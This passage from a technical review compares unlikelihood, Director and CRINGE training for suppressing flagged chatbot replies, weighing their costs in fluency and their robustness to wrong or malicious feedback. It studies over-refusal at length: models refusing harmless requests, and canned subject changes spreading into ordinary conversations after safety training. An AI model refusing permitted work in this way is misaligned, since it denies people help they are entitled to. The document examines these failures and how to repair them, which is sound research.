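The two best trained models wrote continuations of about the same length, so length doesn't explain the difference between them. If anything, the table makes Director look better than a like-for-like comparison would, because its best version learned from repeats of up to four tokens, with longer ones counting more, while sequence-level unlikelihood targeted only three-token repeats. When Director also learned only from three-token repeats, it scored 25.3, compared with 16.3 for unlikelihood.

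Unlikelihood, however, had an advantage in its training data. In a tenth of its training batches, the model generated new text and was penalized for repeats, so it kept training on its current mistakes. Director learned from text that the original GPT-2 had generated before training began. Director therefore took less compute to train, but it may have learned to avoid some repeats that it was no longer likely to produce.

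Forbidding repeated three-token sequences during generation scored almost as well as Director overall and needed no training. It removed nearly all the longer repeats but left more repeated single tokens, and in the examples Arora and colleagues show, the output tended to repeat the same idea in slightly different words.

CRINGE was not part of that experiment, but Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) later tested it on the same task in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They started with another GPT-2 model of the same size, which produced almost the same number of repeated three-token sequences as the earlier model, 15.2 per continuation. One round of CRINGE reduced this to 1.18, between the earlier results for sequence-level unlikelihood (1.09) and Director (1.48). Human continuations had 0.89.

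The training data differed, so these figures allow only a rough comparison. Xu, Lee and colleagues used 49,285 pairs of continuations, each with a repetitive text as the negative example and a text without repeats as the positive one. CRINGE therefore penalised every token of a repetitive text, even those outside the repeats, whereas the other two methods had labels for individual tokens. CRINGE's F1 fell from 11.65 to 11.25 after one round. A second round raised it again, but not above the starting model's. Sequence-level unlikelihood had slightly improved on its own starting point.

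## What do the methods cost in fluency?

Training against flagged text can make a model less fluent in three ways. The model may become worse at predicting what people write, it may write sentences that are ungrammatical or make no sense, or it may write clear, grammatical sentences that have little to do with the conversation. Any of these can happen without the others, and no single measure detects all three.

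Perplexity on human text detects the first problem but reveals little about the other two, because it is calculated without generating any replies. The surest way to find garbled sentences is to have people judge grammar and readability. A cheaper way is to score the replies with a larger language model, since garbled text has a high perplexity, but so does a sensible reply to which the larger model gives a low probability. People can also judge relevance, and F1 overlap gives some indication of it, because an off-topic reply usually shares few words with the human one. But F1 ignores word order, so scrambling a reply doesn't change its score.

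These measures can give opposite results. In a repetition experiment by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 24.2 on human text after likelihood training, 28.6 after unlikelihood training and 31.8 after training with their own method, CLICK. Judges still found CLICK's writing more fluent than unlikelihood's, by 36% to 24%, partly because they were told to count repetition as a lack of fluency.

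### Perplexity on FITS

Adolphs and colleagues calculated each model's perplexity on the human replies in FITS.

| Method | Validation | Test, familiar topics | Test, new topics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot 2 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Unlikelihood | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Director | 9.9 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| Director, shared heads | 12.4 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 11.8 |
| CRINGE, one round | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
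| CRINGE, two rounds | 10.6 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 10.8 |

On average, the models trained with unlikelihood, Director and one round of CRINGE all predicted human replies better than the original model, as measured by perplexity. The penalties may still have hurt fluency, because these models also learned from good FITS replies and another set of search-based conversations through the likelihood loss, which could have lowered perplexity by itself. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the good replies alone, so it can't separate their benefit from any harm the penalties did.

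After the second round of CRINGE, perplexity on new topics rose to 11.6, compared with 9.3 for the original model, but on familiar topics it stayed slightly below the original's. This fits the suggestion that the model overfitted. Another possible cause is that the good examples added in the second round were the model's own replies, so the likelihood loss may have reinforced its own phrasing over people's.

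Average F1 nevertheless stayed at 17.8 in both rounds. F1 depends only on the reply the model writes, while perplexity depends on the probability it gives to every token in the human reply. Suppose the model gives "terrier" a probability of 0.50 and "poodle", the word the person used, 0.10. If training changes these to 0.55 and 0.05, greedy search still picks "terrier" and F1 stays the same, but the perplexity of "poodle" doubles from 10 to 20. Average perplexity rose from 9.5 to 10.8, the same rise as if a little under a fifth of the human tokens had lost half their probability and the rest had kept theirs.

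Director with shared heads had the worst perplexity, but its F1 of 17.5 equalled that of unlikelihood, which had the best perplexity. The rule for combining the heads may explain this. This version's classifier values normally rise with the logits, so multiplying the language model's probabilities by them makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less so. If Adolphs and colleagues calculated perplexity from the combined probabilities, it would worsen whenever a person chose a less likely word, although the model's own first choice would stay the same.

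### What Director's classifier costs

Arora and colleagues suggest that the slight rise in the perplexity of Director's language-model head might disappear in larger models. They repeated the safety test at 3 billion parameters but reported only safety and F1, not perplexity.

A larger drop in quality can occur during generation. Director's F1 on ordinary conversations fell steadily as γ, the classifier's strength, rose. The safest models combined a low weight on the classifier's loss during training with a high γ during generation. At the chosen setting of γ = 5, the drop was small, from 15.9 for the original model to 15.6. F1 measures only word overlap, so it doesn't show whether the replies became less grammatical, less relevant or just different.

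A high γ can override grammar. Suppose the language-model head gives a word that fits the sentence a probability of 0.5 and a word that doesn't fit 0.002, while the classifier gives them 0.3 and 0.9. At γ = 1, the fitting word is still 83 times as likely as the other. At γ = 5, the two are about equally likely, because the classifier, which wasn't trained specifically on grammar, has cancelled out nearly all of the language-model head's preference for the fitting word.

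Freezing the transformer and the language-model head weakens the classifier but keeps the language-model head's perplexity unchanged. The replies can still get worse, because the classifier affects the choice of every token. In the contradiction test, the frozen version had an F1 of 16.6, while both the original model and the ordinary Director had 17.1. In the safety test, the frozen version scored only 0.1 higher than the ordinary one. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that freezing the language model improves replies once the classifier is on.

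### What the broken replies look like

The appendix of the CRINGE paper shows replies from each method in six conversations. Each method produced at least one bad reply, but hardly any are ungrammatical.

In one conversation, someone complains about traffic and says that flying would be better. The original model replies that it would be nice to take off and land without worrying about traffic. The unlikelihood model's reply starts with the same words but expresses a wish to "take off and land at the same time". Director's reply is about films and video games instead of traffic.

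When a user asked for information about German shepherds, Director replied, "Crixus is one of the most popular dogs in the world," and added that he was very popular. After one round of CRINGE, the chatbot replied as if it were the user, asking whether the breed had a lot of energy and saying it was looking for an active dog. The models trained with unlikelihood and with two rounds of CRINGE gave sensible but brief descriptions.

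CRINGE produced its most disjointed replies in a conversation with someone in jail for stealing gum. When asked what they had done the previous time, the one-round model wrote, "I got to see her tomorrow. I have to go." The two-round model began "I stole... I got in trouble" and then asked two questions.

The generation settings may have contributed to this. Adolphs and colleagues required at least 20 tokens per reply and blocked repeated three-token sequences. A natural answer to the question about jail could be much shorter, so the models had to keep generating text, and the original model also added an irrelevant question about free time. Every method had the same settings, but a model that has learned to avoid certain continuations may be less able to reach the required length fluently.

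Several replies change the subject. In a conversation about gambling in Las Vegas, the replies from the unlikelihood model, Director and both CRINGE models all end with a question about hobbies or free time. Such questions can't contradict anything the speaker said earlier, so a contradiction classifier won't flag them. They are also unlikely to lower F1 on small talk, where people often ask about hobbies. The original model's reply stayed on topic, but in it the speaker claims not to gamble much, after just saying how much they were looking forward to it.

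Arora and colleagues noticed that Director's safe replies could be more generic or less connected to the message, though they thought this might be a good way to handle abuse. Director made a more serious error in one of their repetition examples. Given the headline that a Canadian woman had survived three days in a car on an Iowa mud road, it wrote a fluent news sentence reporting that she had died.

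A few printed examples can show kinds of failure but not how common they are. The human judgements from Zheng and colleagues' safety test are a better guide to frequency. Besides toxicity, the judges compared each method's replies with CLICK's for fluency and for topicality, meaning how natural, relevant and logical they were. The researchers also measured the replies' perplexity under a larger BlenderBot model.

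| Method | Perplexity of replies | More fluent than CLICK | Less fluent | More topical than CLICK | Less topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on safe replies only | 5.23 | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Unlikelihood | 6.32 | 21% | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| Director | 7.93 | 17% | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| CRINGE, token-level loss | 9.06 | 19% | 24% | 18% | 20% |

*The remaining judgements were ties. CLICK's own replies had a perplexity of 6.48.*

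The first row is the control missing from the FITS comparison, a model trained on safe replies alone. Compared with that model, perplexity was 21% higher with unlikelihood, 52% higher with Director and 73% higher with CRINGE. Yet judges saw almost no difference in fluency between any of the three and CLICK. They rated CRINGE slightly lower, in line with its high perplexity, but the gap of 5 percentage points could be due to chance. One explanation for the mismatch between perplexity and the judges' ratings is that the larger model, which had no safety training of this kind, assigned a high probability to hostile replies to hostile messages and a low probability to polite ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest something similar for their sentiment experiments, where continuing a positive text negatively also raised perplexity. Nobody compared the three methods' replies with those of the model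 trained only on safe text, so the human judgements don't show how the negative examples themselves affected fluency.

### Damage from unlikelihood, and proposed repairs

The evidence of a cost is clearer for token-level unlikelihood training. In *Straight to the Gradient*, Lin, Han and Joty (2021) trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles three times with each method. Average perplexity was 13.2 with likelihood training and 16.1 with unlikelihood at α = 1. Both methods used the same text, so the penalty caused the increase.

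ScaleGrad, an alternative to unlikelihood, has no separate penalty. Before computing the likelihood loss, it multiplies the probability of every token that hasn't yet appeared in the passage by a factor such as 0.2, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. The model has to give a new token a higher logit to reach the same loss, so it learns to favour new tokens. Perplexity rose only to 14.2, and the share of duplicate three-word sequences fell to 14.3%, compared with 29.1% for unlikelihood. On a different collection of text, however, the same ScaleGrad model had a perplexity of 40.7, hardly better than unlikelihood's 41.2 and well above likelihood training's 34.0.

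Two native English speakers preferred ScaleGrad's continuations to unlikelihood's in 70.5% of comparisons. They judged relevance, grammar and readability together, so the result doesn't show that unlikelihood harmed grammar in particular. In an example from the paper, the unlikelihood model's sentences are grammatical, but one appears twice.

Irrelevant tokens' logits start to rise once the flagged token's probability exceeds 1/(1 + α), and this is a more plausible cause of the lost fluency than the one Lin and colleagues propose. They argue that above this threshold, training will lower the correct token's probability because this makes the token's gradient smaller. But training moves each logit against its gradient, whether or not the gradient shrinks, and both the likelihood loss and the unlikelihood loss raise the correct token's logit. The correct token can still lose probability if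 another token's logit rises faster, but this requires a large α. If the flagged token has probability 0.20, an irrelevant token 0.75 and the correct one 0.05, α has to exceed about 17. At α = 1, a small step acting directly on the logits always makes the correct token more likely.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, share Lin and colleagues' concern and propose a different repair. They studied chatbots that copy too much from a passage of background knowledge. At each position, their method penalises only the word from the passage that the model rates most likely, and multiplies the penalty by

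cos((1 − p)π) + 1

which falls from 2 when p is 1 to 0 when p is 0. The penalty therefore fades faster than usual as the word becomes less likely. With this weighting, perplexity on familiar topics was 20.9, compared with 23.7 without it. Plain unlikelihood had 22.9, slightly better than the 23.8 of likelihood training, so the penalty doesn't always make prediction worse.

Five annotators also judged which replies were more coherent with the conversation. They preferred the new method in 22.8% of judgements and plain unlikelihood in 6.8%, and the other 70.4% were ties. The new method also includes a second loss that works on whole replies, so the weighting may not account for all of the difference.

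Yang and colleagues concentrate the penalty on tokens the model is confident about, which makes sense when the fault is confident copying. The loss from Pei and colleagues penalizes those tokens less, because in mathematical reasoning they are often just punctuation. A developer therefore needs to know whether the model's most confident tokens are the faulty ones before choosing a method.

### How the likelihood loss and α limit the damage

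When a model is trained against flagged replies, the likelihood loss acts only on other examples, unlike in the token-level training of Welleck and colleagues. It therefore protects a harmless phrase in a flagged reply only to the extent that good replies use similar language in similar contexts.

When a model has no good replies to learn from, something else has to keep it from drifting. Pei and colleagues add a term that penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model without this term, its distance from the original swung sharply, and training collapsed around step 120. BlenderBot 3x likewise became incoherent when its developers supplied unsafe replies as negative examples without replacements.

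The weight α determines how much of this protection the penalty can override. F1 changed more slowly than perplexity as α rose in the word-frequency experiment by Li and colleagues.

| α | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 11.4 | 19.9 |
| 1 | 11.4 | 20.0 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 20.1 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 19.0 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 17.4 |

People preferred the α = 100 model to the likelihood model, so conversation can improve despite a modest loss on both measures. Random sampling can also reduce a model's use of common words, and it leaves perplexity at 11.4 because it doesn't change the model. But the sampling setting closest to α = 100 in its use of common words had an F1 of only 16.0.

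Fluency depends on how often the penalty is applied as well as on its weight. Lagutin and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 by alternating between likelihood and unlikelihood updates. Reducing the rate of unlikelihood updates from 0.5 to 0.25 lowered perplexity from 19.4 to 18.8, while repetition under greedy search stayed at about 5.5%. At the lower rate, adding reinforcement learning updates that rewarded varied text cut repetition to 0.8%, with a perplexity of 18.6. A weight α that works in one experiment may therefore be too strong in another where flagged text makes up more of the training.

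## When do the methods suppress too much?

A model can stay fluent and still lose replies it ought to give. This happens in three main ways: training penalises harmless words because they appeared in a flagged reply, the model falls back on bland replies that no safety classifier would flag, or a safe reply meant for difficult moments turns up in every conversation.

### Harmless words in flagged replies

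Suppose a chatbot starts every answer with either "Happy", as in "Happy to help!", or "Sure", and users flag some answers because of mistakes further on. Take equal numbers of good and flagged answers. Let g be the share of good answers that start with "Happy" and b the share of flagged ones that do. If the model gives "Happy" probability p, the unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p) for a flagged "Happy" and −log p for a flagged "Sure". Flagging "Sure" therefore has the same effect as approving "Happy". Adding the likelihood loss and minimising the total gives

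p = (g + α × (1 − b)) / (1 + α)

The CRINGE loss gives the same result, because each word is the only available alternative to the other.

If both of Director's heads learn these frequencies perfectly, the language-model head gives "Happy" probability g. The classifier head then scores each word by the fraction of answers starting with that word that people approved, which is g / (g + b) for "Happy".

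| Training | 50% of good answers and 80% of flagged ones start with "Happy" | 80% of both start with "Happy" |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 50% | 80% |
| Unlikelihood or CRINGE, α = 1 | 35% | 50% |
| Director, γ = 1 | 35% | 80% |
| Director, γ = 5 | 4% | 80% |

*The figures are the probability that the trained model starts with "Happy".*

When "Happy" is more common in flagged answers than in good ones, every method makes it less likely, and Director at γ = 5 almost eliminates it. When it is equally common in both, Director doesn't change its probability, because the classifier gives both words 0.5 and the factor cancels. Unlikelihood and CRINGE still cut it from 80% to 50%, because they penalise a word each time it appears in a flagged answer, however often good answers use it, and the likelihood loss only partly offsets this. Real models have far more than two options at each position,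 so the example shows the direction of these effects but not their size.

Pei and colleagues warn that penalising ordinary grammatical words in this way could damage a model's basic reasoning ability.

Losing "Happy" does little harm because "Sure" can replace it, but losing a word with no substitute is worse. A health chatbot's flagged replies might often mention "cancer" because its advice about cancer was poor. If Director's classifier gives "cancer" 0.5 and the vaguer "something" 0.9, then at γ = 5 the probability of "cancer" relative to "something" falls by a factor of about 19. Even if the language-model head gives "cancer" 16 times the probability of "something", the vaguer word becomes slightly more likely. At γ = 1, "cancer" would still be about nine times as likely.

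An operator who notices this can lower γ. A developer using unlikelihood or CRINGE can retrain with a lower α or with more good replies that use the word. Developers can also penalise only some of the tokens in a flagged reply, as *Reasons to Reject?* (2023) does using written criticism.

### Polite changes of subject

Adolphs and colleagues print replies to three toxic comments, and all three of the CRINGE model's replies begin with "I'm sorry". One commenter hoped that some people would die, and the model's reply included the question "Do you have any hobbies to take your mind off of it?" Its reply to an obscene comment included "I'm sorry you feel that way. Do you have any pets?" and a claim to have a cat. Director generated almost the same reply about hobbies, but its reply to the obscene comment was offensive.

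Arora and colleagues noticed a similar tendency in Director. In one of their examples, a Wikipedia editor says they will stop editing and tells someone that he doesn't deserve to be an administrator. Director responds, "Thank you for the offer," although nobody has offered anything, and adds that it has neither the time nor the inclination. The original model's reply engages with the dispute but also contains an insult.

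Sometimes the bland reply is the better one. When another user angrily demanded an end to harassing messages, Director's reply was an apology and a claim that it had only been trying to help, while the original model's was to swear back. In a conversation about the best-selling phone of 2010, the original model named the iPhone 5S, which didn't exist then. Director's reply agreed with the other speaker's last message and included a question about hobbies besides Instagram.

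All three methods can produce bland replies, for different reasons. The safety labels don't measure relevance, so an irrelevant question about pets counts as much as a thoughtful answer if both are safe. Director applies this judgement at every token, which favours words that are common in approved text. Explicit label normalization may strengthen this preference because it pushes the scores of unlabelled words towards 0.5, while words like "sorry" can score well above that.

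CRINGE's second round of training can make bland replies more common through a feedback loop. If the model answers an insult by asking about pets, the classifier labels the reply good, and the likelihood loss then makes that reply more probable. Unlikelihood training doesn't create this loop when developers use it only on a fixed set of flagged replies. It moves probability to the model's next most likely tokens, so the new replies are bland only if those likely alternatives are bland.

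The main experiments probably would not reveal this problem. They measured safety on toxic comments and F1 on friendly small talk, so a chatbot that changes the subject whenever a message sounds hostile could score well on both. Neither test includes messages that sound alarming but need a proper answer, such as a question from someone whose friend has threatened suicide.

### The BlenderBot 3x safety experiment

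Xu and colleagues tested several ways to make a chatbot safer without making it evasive. They used the 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3 and started from their own training recipe. The recipe trained the chatbot to imitate replies that a reward model labeled good and applied the CRINGE loss to those labeled bad. This had raised the reward-model score but hadn't made the chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies had fallen from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers suggest that safety was only one of many qualities the reward model measured, and that some of the replies it labeled good were unsafe.

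They then added different safety examples to the same training data. The test conversations ranged from level 0, in which BlenderBot 3's original safety classifier had flagged no messages, to level 3, in which it had flagged at least 5%.

| Added safety examples | Rated good | F1 | Safe, level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 17.48 | 97.8% | 90.2% | 79.6% | 59.8% |
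| Unsafe replies as negative examples | 71.3% | 12.27 | 98.0% | 90.4% | 79.4% | 64.8% |
| One canned reply as a positive example | 39.7% | 13.82 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Varied canned replies as positive examples | 87.7% | 15.59 | 100% | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |
| Varied canned replies, positive in unsafe contexts and negative in safe ones | 90.4% | 17.18 | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| The same, plus unsafe replies as negative examples | 88.8% | 17.35 | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

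The first attempt applied the CRINGE loss to unsafe replies that the chatbot had given on the public website. The reward-model score fell by 19 points and F1 by almost a third, while safety at level 3 rose by only 5 points, to about where it had been in the original BlenderBot 3. The model often wrote incoherent messages. Xu and colleagues think that it lacked good examples of what to say about sensitive subjects, since the loss only trained it away from unsafe replies.

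The CRINGE loss relies on the model's own alternatives, which may also have been poor in hostile conversations. Adolphs and colleagues got much better results with the same loss, but their safety data included safe comments as positive examples in addition to the toxic comments.

In the next attempt, the researchers replaced each of the chatbot's unsafe replies with the sentence "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" and trained the model to imitate it. Safety became nearly perfect, but the reward-model score fell sharply. The researchers concluded that the model had also begun to use the canned reply in harmless conversations.

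They don't report how often it did so, and the reward model may also have scored the canned reply poorly after unsafe messages, where it was appropriate. F1 was misleading here. It was higher for this model (13.82) than for the incoherent one (12.27), although the reward model rated far fewer of this model's replies as good.

According to Xu and colleagues, one reason for the overuse is that a single sentence appears so often in training that the model may not connect it with the surrounding conversation. They therefore wrote several templates that identified the sensitive subject by inserting a name or other term from the user's latest message. With these replies, the reward-model score recovered to 87.7% with no loss of safety, but F1 recovered only to 15.59 and the model still gave the safe replies too often.

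To correct this, they made the canned replies negative examples in safe conversations but kept them as positive examples in unsafe ones. The CRINGE loss then penalised the model for changing the subject unnecessarily. The reward-model score returned to 90.4% and F1 rose to 17.18, close to its value before any safety training. At least 99.6% of replies were safe at every level.

These negative examples had two advantages over the unsafe replies. An overused canned reply has a high probability, so the loss pushes hard against it. In an ordinary conversation, the model's alternatives are also usually reasonable, so the token that gains probability is likely to be a good one. The researchers didn't test unlikelihood training or Director on these examples. Unlikelihood training might work as well, since it also pushes hardest on probable tokens, and Director's classifier could learn from the same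 examples if the canned reply were labelled as wanted in one context and unwanted in another.

This time, adding the unsafe replies as negative examples lowered the reward-model score by 1.6 points instead of 19. Xu and colleagues call the result a slight improvement, but safety rose by at most 0.2 points and F1 by 0.17, so the benefit is doubtful. The comparison does show that negative examples do far less damage when the model also has positive examples for the same kind of conversation. A developer can also use negative examples to counter over-suppression by flagging evasive replies.

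No people judged these models, and the classifier that measured their safety had also selected the unsafe replies for training. The near-perfect safety scores therefore show that the models used the safe replies where that classifier would otherwise have flagged their output as unsafe.

### Why a safe reply spreads

Modern assistants have a similar problem, usually called over-refusal or false refusal. After safety training, they may decline harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested how the wording of the safety examples contributes to this. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe answers, changing only the form of the safe answers.

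They tested the results on harmless requests from XSTest that were written to look harmful, and on harmful requests from another benchmark, MaliciousInstruct.

| Form of the safe answers | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal sentence, then reasons | 39% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusal sentences, then reasons | 55% | 2% |
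| Reasons only | 71% | 6% |
| Reasons only, naming the specific request | 80% | 5% |

As in the BlenderBot 3x experiment, varied wording reduced the overuse, and answers tied to the specific request reduced it further. Thanking the user did almost as much harm as refusing, which suggests that much of the problem comes from repeating a fixed opening, regardless of its content. The overuse came from imitating positive examples, so a developer who adds safe replies to repair the damage from negative examples can create over-suppression through the ordinary likelihood loss.

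In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the refusal sentence only to answers about requests containing one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88%. The effect sometimes spread to requests without the chosen word. The model answered 60% of harmless requests about money when no training answer had the refusal sentence. This fell to 36% when they added the sentence for "money", and to 42% when they added it for any of the other four words they tested.

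*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers an explanation for this spread. A base model already treats toxic prompts and prompts that only look toxic as highly similar, so what it learns about one during safety training carries over to the other. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that models refused harmless requests more often when their meaning was close to phrases associated with refusal. It proposes training on harmless requests that resemble those phrases, instead of relying on general harmless text. For a chatbot like BlenderBot 3x, this would mean penalising the canned reply in safe conversations about sensitive subjects as well as in small talk.

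### Wrongful refusals as negative examples

In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used refusals of harmless requests as negative examples. They built a program that rewrites and combines prompts to make a model more likely to refuse them, while OpenAI's GPT-4o checks that the prompts remain harmless. One such prompt asks for a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor". GPT-4o then wrote a helpful answer and a refusal for each of 3,000 prompts.

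The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 on safety data and these examples. They trained one version only to imitate the helpful answers, and another with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another. The refusals served as the rejected replies. They measured how often each model refused harmless requests from XSTest, harmful requests from HarmBench, and requests from JailbreakV, which try to trick a model into doing something harmful.

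| Training | XSTest, harmless | HarmBench, harmful | JailbreakV, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11% | 94% | 53% |
| Safety data only | 47% | 100% | 81% |
| Safety data and helpful answers | 6% | 96% | 74% |
| Safety data and DPO, with refusals rejected | 2% | 89% | 66% |

*The figures are the share of requests refused.*

Safety training alone more than quadrupled wrongful refusals. Imitating helpful answers removed most of them, and DPO then cut the rate from 6% to 2% but also reduced correct refusals. The table identifies refusals by their opening words, so it misses those phrased differently. When a GPT model judged the replies instead, the model trained with DPO refused 95% of HarmBench requests, almost the same as after imitation. On JailbreakV, though, DPO still lowered the share of requests refused from 74% to 67%, while wrongful refusals on XSTest fell only from 7%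 to 5%.

The negative examples brought a small gain and a larger loss, whereas in BlenderBot 3x they restored conversation quality with almost no loss of safety. One possible reason is that the JailbreakV requests are disguised and so harder to tell apart from harmless ones. The comparison also changes both the examples and the training method, so the loss may come partly from DPO itself.

In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), who include two of the BlenderBot 3x team, penalised unsafe replies and wrongful refusals together. They used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a reply that was safe and didn't refuse a harmless request, and 0 for any other reply, so a model couldn't score well by refusing everything. They also trained a second model to criticise unsafe or evasive replies so that the first could revise them. Unsafe replies fell from 39.0% to 4.6% on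 one set of adversarial prompts, and wrongful refusals fell from 45.3% to 9.9% on a set of harmless ones.

In the same study, filters that replace unsafe replies with refusals made wrongful refusals more common. BlenderBot 3's public website used this kind of filter, but replaced the reply with a canned change of subject. Revising a reply can keep its useful parts, but it requires running a second model, and the reported gains come from the revision and the reward together.

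## What happens when the flags are wrong?

Xu and colleagues had paid annotators judge replies that BlenderBot 3's users had disliked, and the annotators thought about half of them were good. They also judged samples of the replies that users had liked or left unrated, in both ordinary and hostile conversations.

| User's reaction | Replies | Judged good | In standard conversations | In adversarial conversations |
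|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Thumbs-down, "other" | 5,195 | 70.5% | 71.1% | 65.9% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 26,747 | 53.2% | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 2,272 | 45.8% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 21,584 | 38.4% | 38.8% | 35.6% |

*A conversation counts as adversarial if the bot's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages.*

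The thumbs-downs are still informative. Annotators rejected about 51% of the disliked replies and 17.5% of those that drew no reaction, so a disliked reply was roughly three times as likely to be bad by their standard. If the samples are representative, missing flags are far more common than wrong ones, because users disliked only about 6% of the replies that annotators would have rejected. A developer who treats every unflagged reply as good will therefore train the model to imitate many bad ones.

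### Disagreement, carelessness and malice

A user and an annotator can disagree in good faith about what a reply should have done. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The complaint is fair, but training against the recipe would also make the model less likely to give it to everyone else. The researchers used a language model to classify complaints taken from real conversations. It classified only 47.9% as calling for a change that should apply to every user with the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications.

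Other flags are wrong through carelessness, as when someone misreads a reply or presses the wrong icon. Annotators make mistakes too, and Xu and colleagues take the high rate of disagreement as a sign of how hard it is for people to judge conversation.

Some users mark good replies as bad, or abusive ones as good, to spoil the training. These users don't seem to cause most of the disputed flags, because annotators upheld "nonsensical" and "off topic" flags slightly more often in adversarial conversations than in standard ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback from hostile users may be genuine.

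That comparison somewhat overstates the accuracy of hostile users' flags. The bot's replies to them were worse to begin with, so even random dislikes would look more accurate. A better test is how much a flag raises the odds that a reply is bad. A "nonsensical" flag multiplied those odds by about 4.7 in standard conversations and 3.5 in adversarial ones. For "off topic" flags, the factors were about 8.8 and 5.9. Flags from adversarial conversations are therefore less informative, but still useful.

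### What each method does with a wrong flag

The formulas for the three methods predict different damage from wrong flags. Suppose a chatbot correctly names Paris as the capital of France, giving "Paris" a probability of 0.95, and a user flags the reply. Unlikelihood training pushes the token's logit down with a gradient of 0.95. If the CRINGE loss samples an alternative token whose probability is 0.02, its gradient is 0.95 / 0.97, or 0.98. An approved reply with the same token pushes the logit up with a gradient of only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. With equal weights on the two losses, it takes 19 approvals to offset one wrong flag under unlikelihood, and about 20 under CRINGE.

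Neither formula depends on whether the flag is right. A correct answer flagged by mistake therefore gets the same push as a wrong answer given with the same confidence, even though a developer wants that push when the flag is correct.

If a good token is flagged by mistake and the model gave it a low probability, unlikelihood barely pushes it down, but CRINGE may push it down noticeably. When the two losses have equal weight, CRINGE always pushes a wrongly flagged token down at least as hard as unlikelihood does.

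The damage over a whole training run depends on how often the flags are wrong. Take a position with one good token and five equally likely alternatives. Every reply in the data uses the good token, but users wrongly flag some of them. If the likelihood loss and the penalty have equal weight, training settles where their pushes balance:

| Share of replies wrongly flagged | Good token, unlikelihood | Good token, CRINGE | Director's classifier value |
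|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

CRINGE ends lower because it compares the good token with one alternative at a time, and any single alternative is less likely than all five together.

The last column is the classifier head's value for the token, not the probability that Director writes it. If label normalization keeps the alternatives near 0.5, wrong flags lower the good token's probability only when they outnumber the approvals. At 50% wrong flags, the classifier head favors neither the good token nor the alternatives, so the choice depends on the language-model head, which doesn't train on flagged text. This is an advantage, but it shrinks if the alternatives' own labels have given them high values.

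Random labeling errors mostly weaken Director. If a classifier trained on correct labels would give a good token 0.9 and an insult 0.1, reversing a random quarter of the labels changes those values to 0.7 and 0.3. At γ = 5, the factor by which the classifier favors the good token then falls from about 59,000 to about 69. An operator can raise γ to compensate, but that also magnifies the classifier's other errors.

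Averaging also works only when the labels conflict. A conversation about an unusual subject may supply one flag and no approvals, and a large network can memorise that label. Averaging doesn't help either if the errors are all in the same direction. If a group of users flags every reply that mentions a certain politician, the classifier will learn to treat the name as unwanted, and the two loss-based methods will suppress it as well.

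All this is inferred from the formulas. Adolphs and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on the labels they had, without adding wrong ones, so nobody has tested whether Director handles wrong labels better. Testing this directly would take little effort, since it would only require reversing a known share of the labels in the safety data and retraining each model.

### Filtering out malicious users

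Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested how wrong labels affect a safety classifier in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). They assigned messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe to simulated users, about ten messages each. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled correctly. The rest were "trolls", who in the main setting reversed 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The researchers trained a classifier with 128 million parameters on 200 of these messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled ones.

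The classifier's error rate was 4% with helpers alone and 31% with trolls. Removing every mislabelled example reduced it to 8%, but that is possible only when someone knows which examples are mislabelled.

The filters that Ju and colleagues tested look for disagreement between a user's labels and a model's predictions:

1. Split the training data into several parts.
2. For each part, train a classifier on the others and have it predict the labels of the part left out.
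3. Remove all the data from any user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often.
4. From the remaining users, remove individual examples on which the label and the prediction disagree.

Skipping step 3 gives an example-level filter, and skipping step 4 gives a user-level one.

| Behaviour of the trolls | No filter | Example-level | User-level | Both | All wrong labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
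| No trolls | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Reverse most labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
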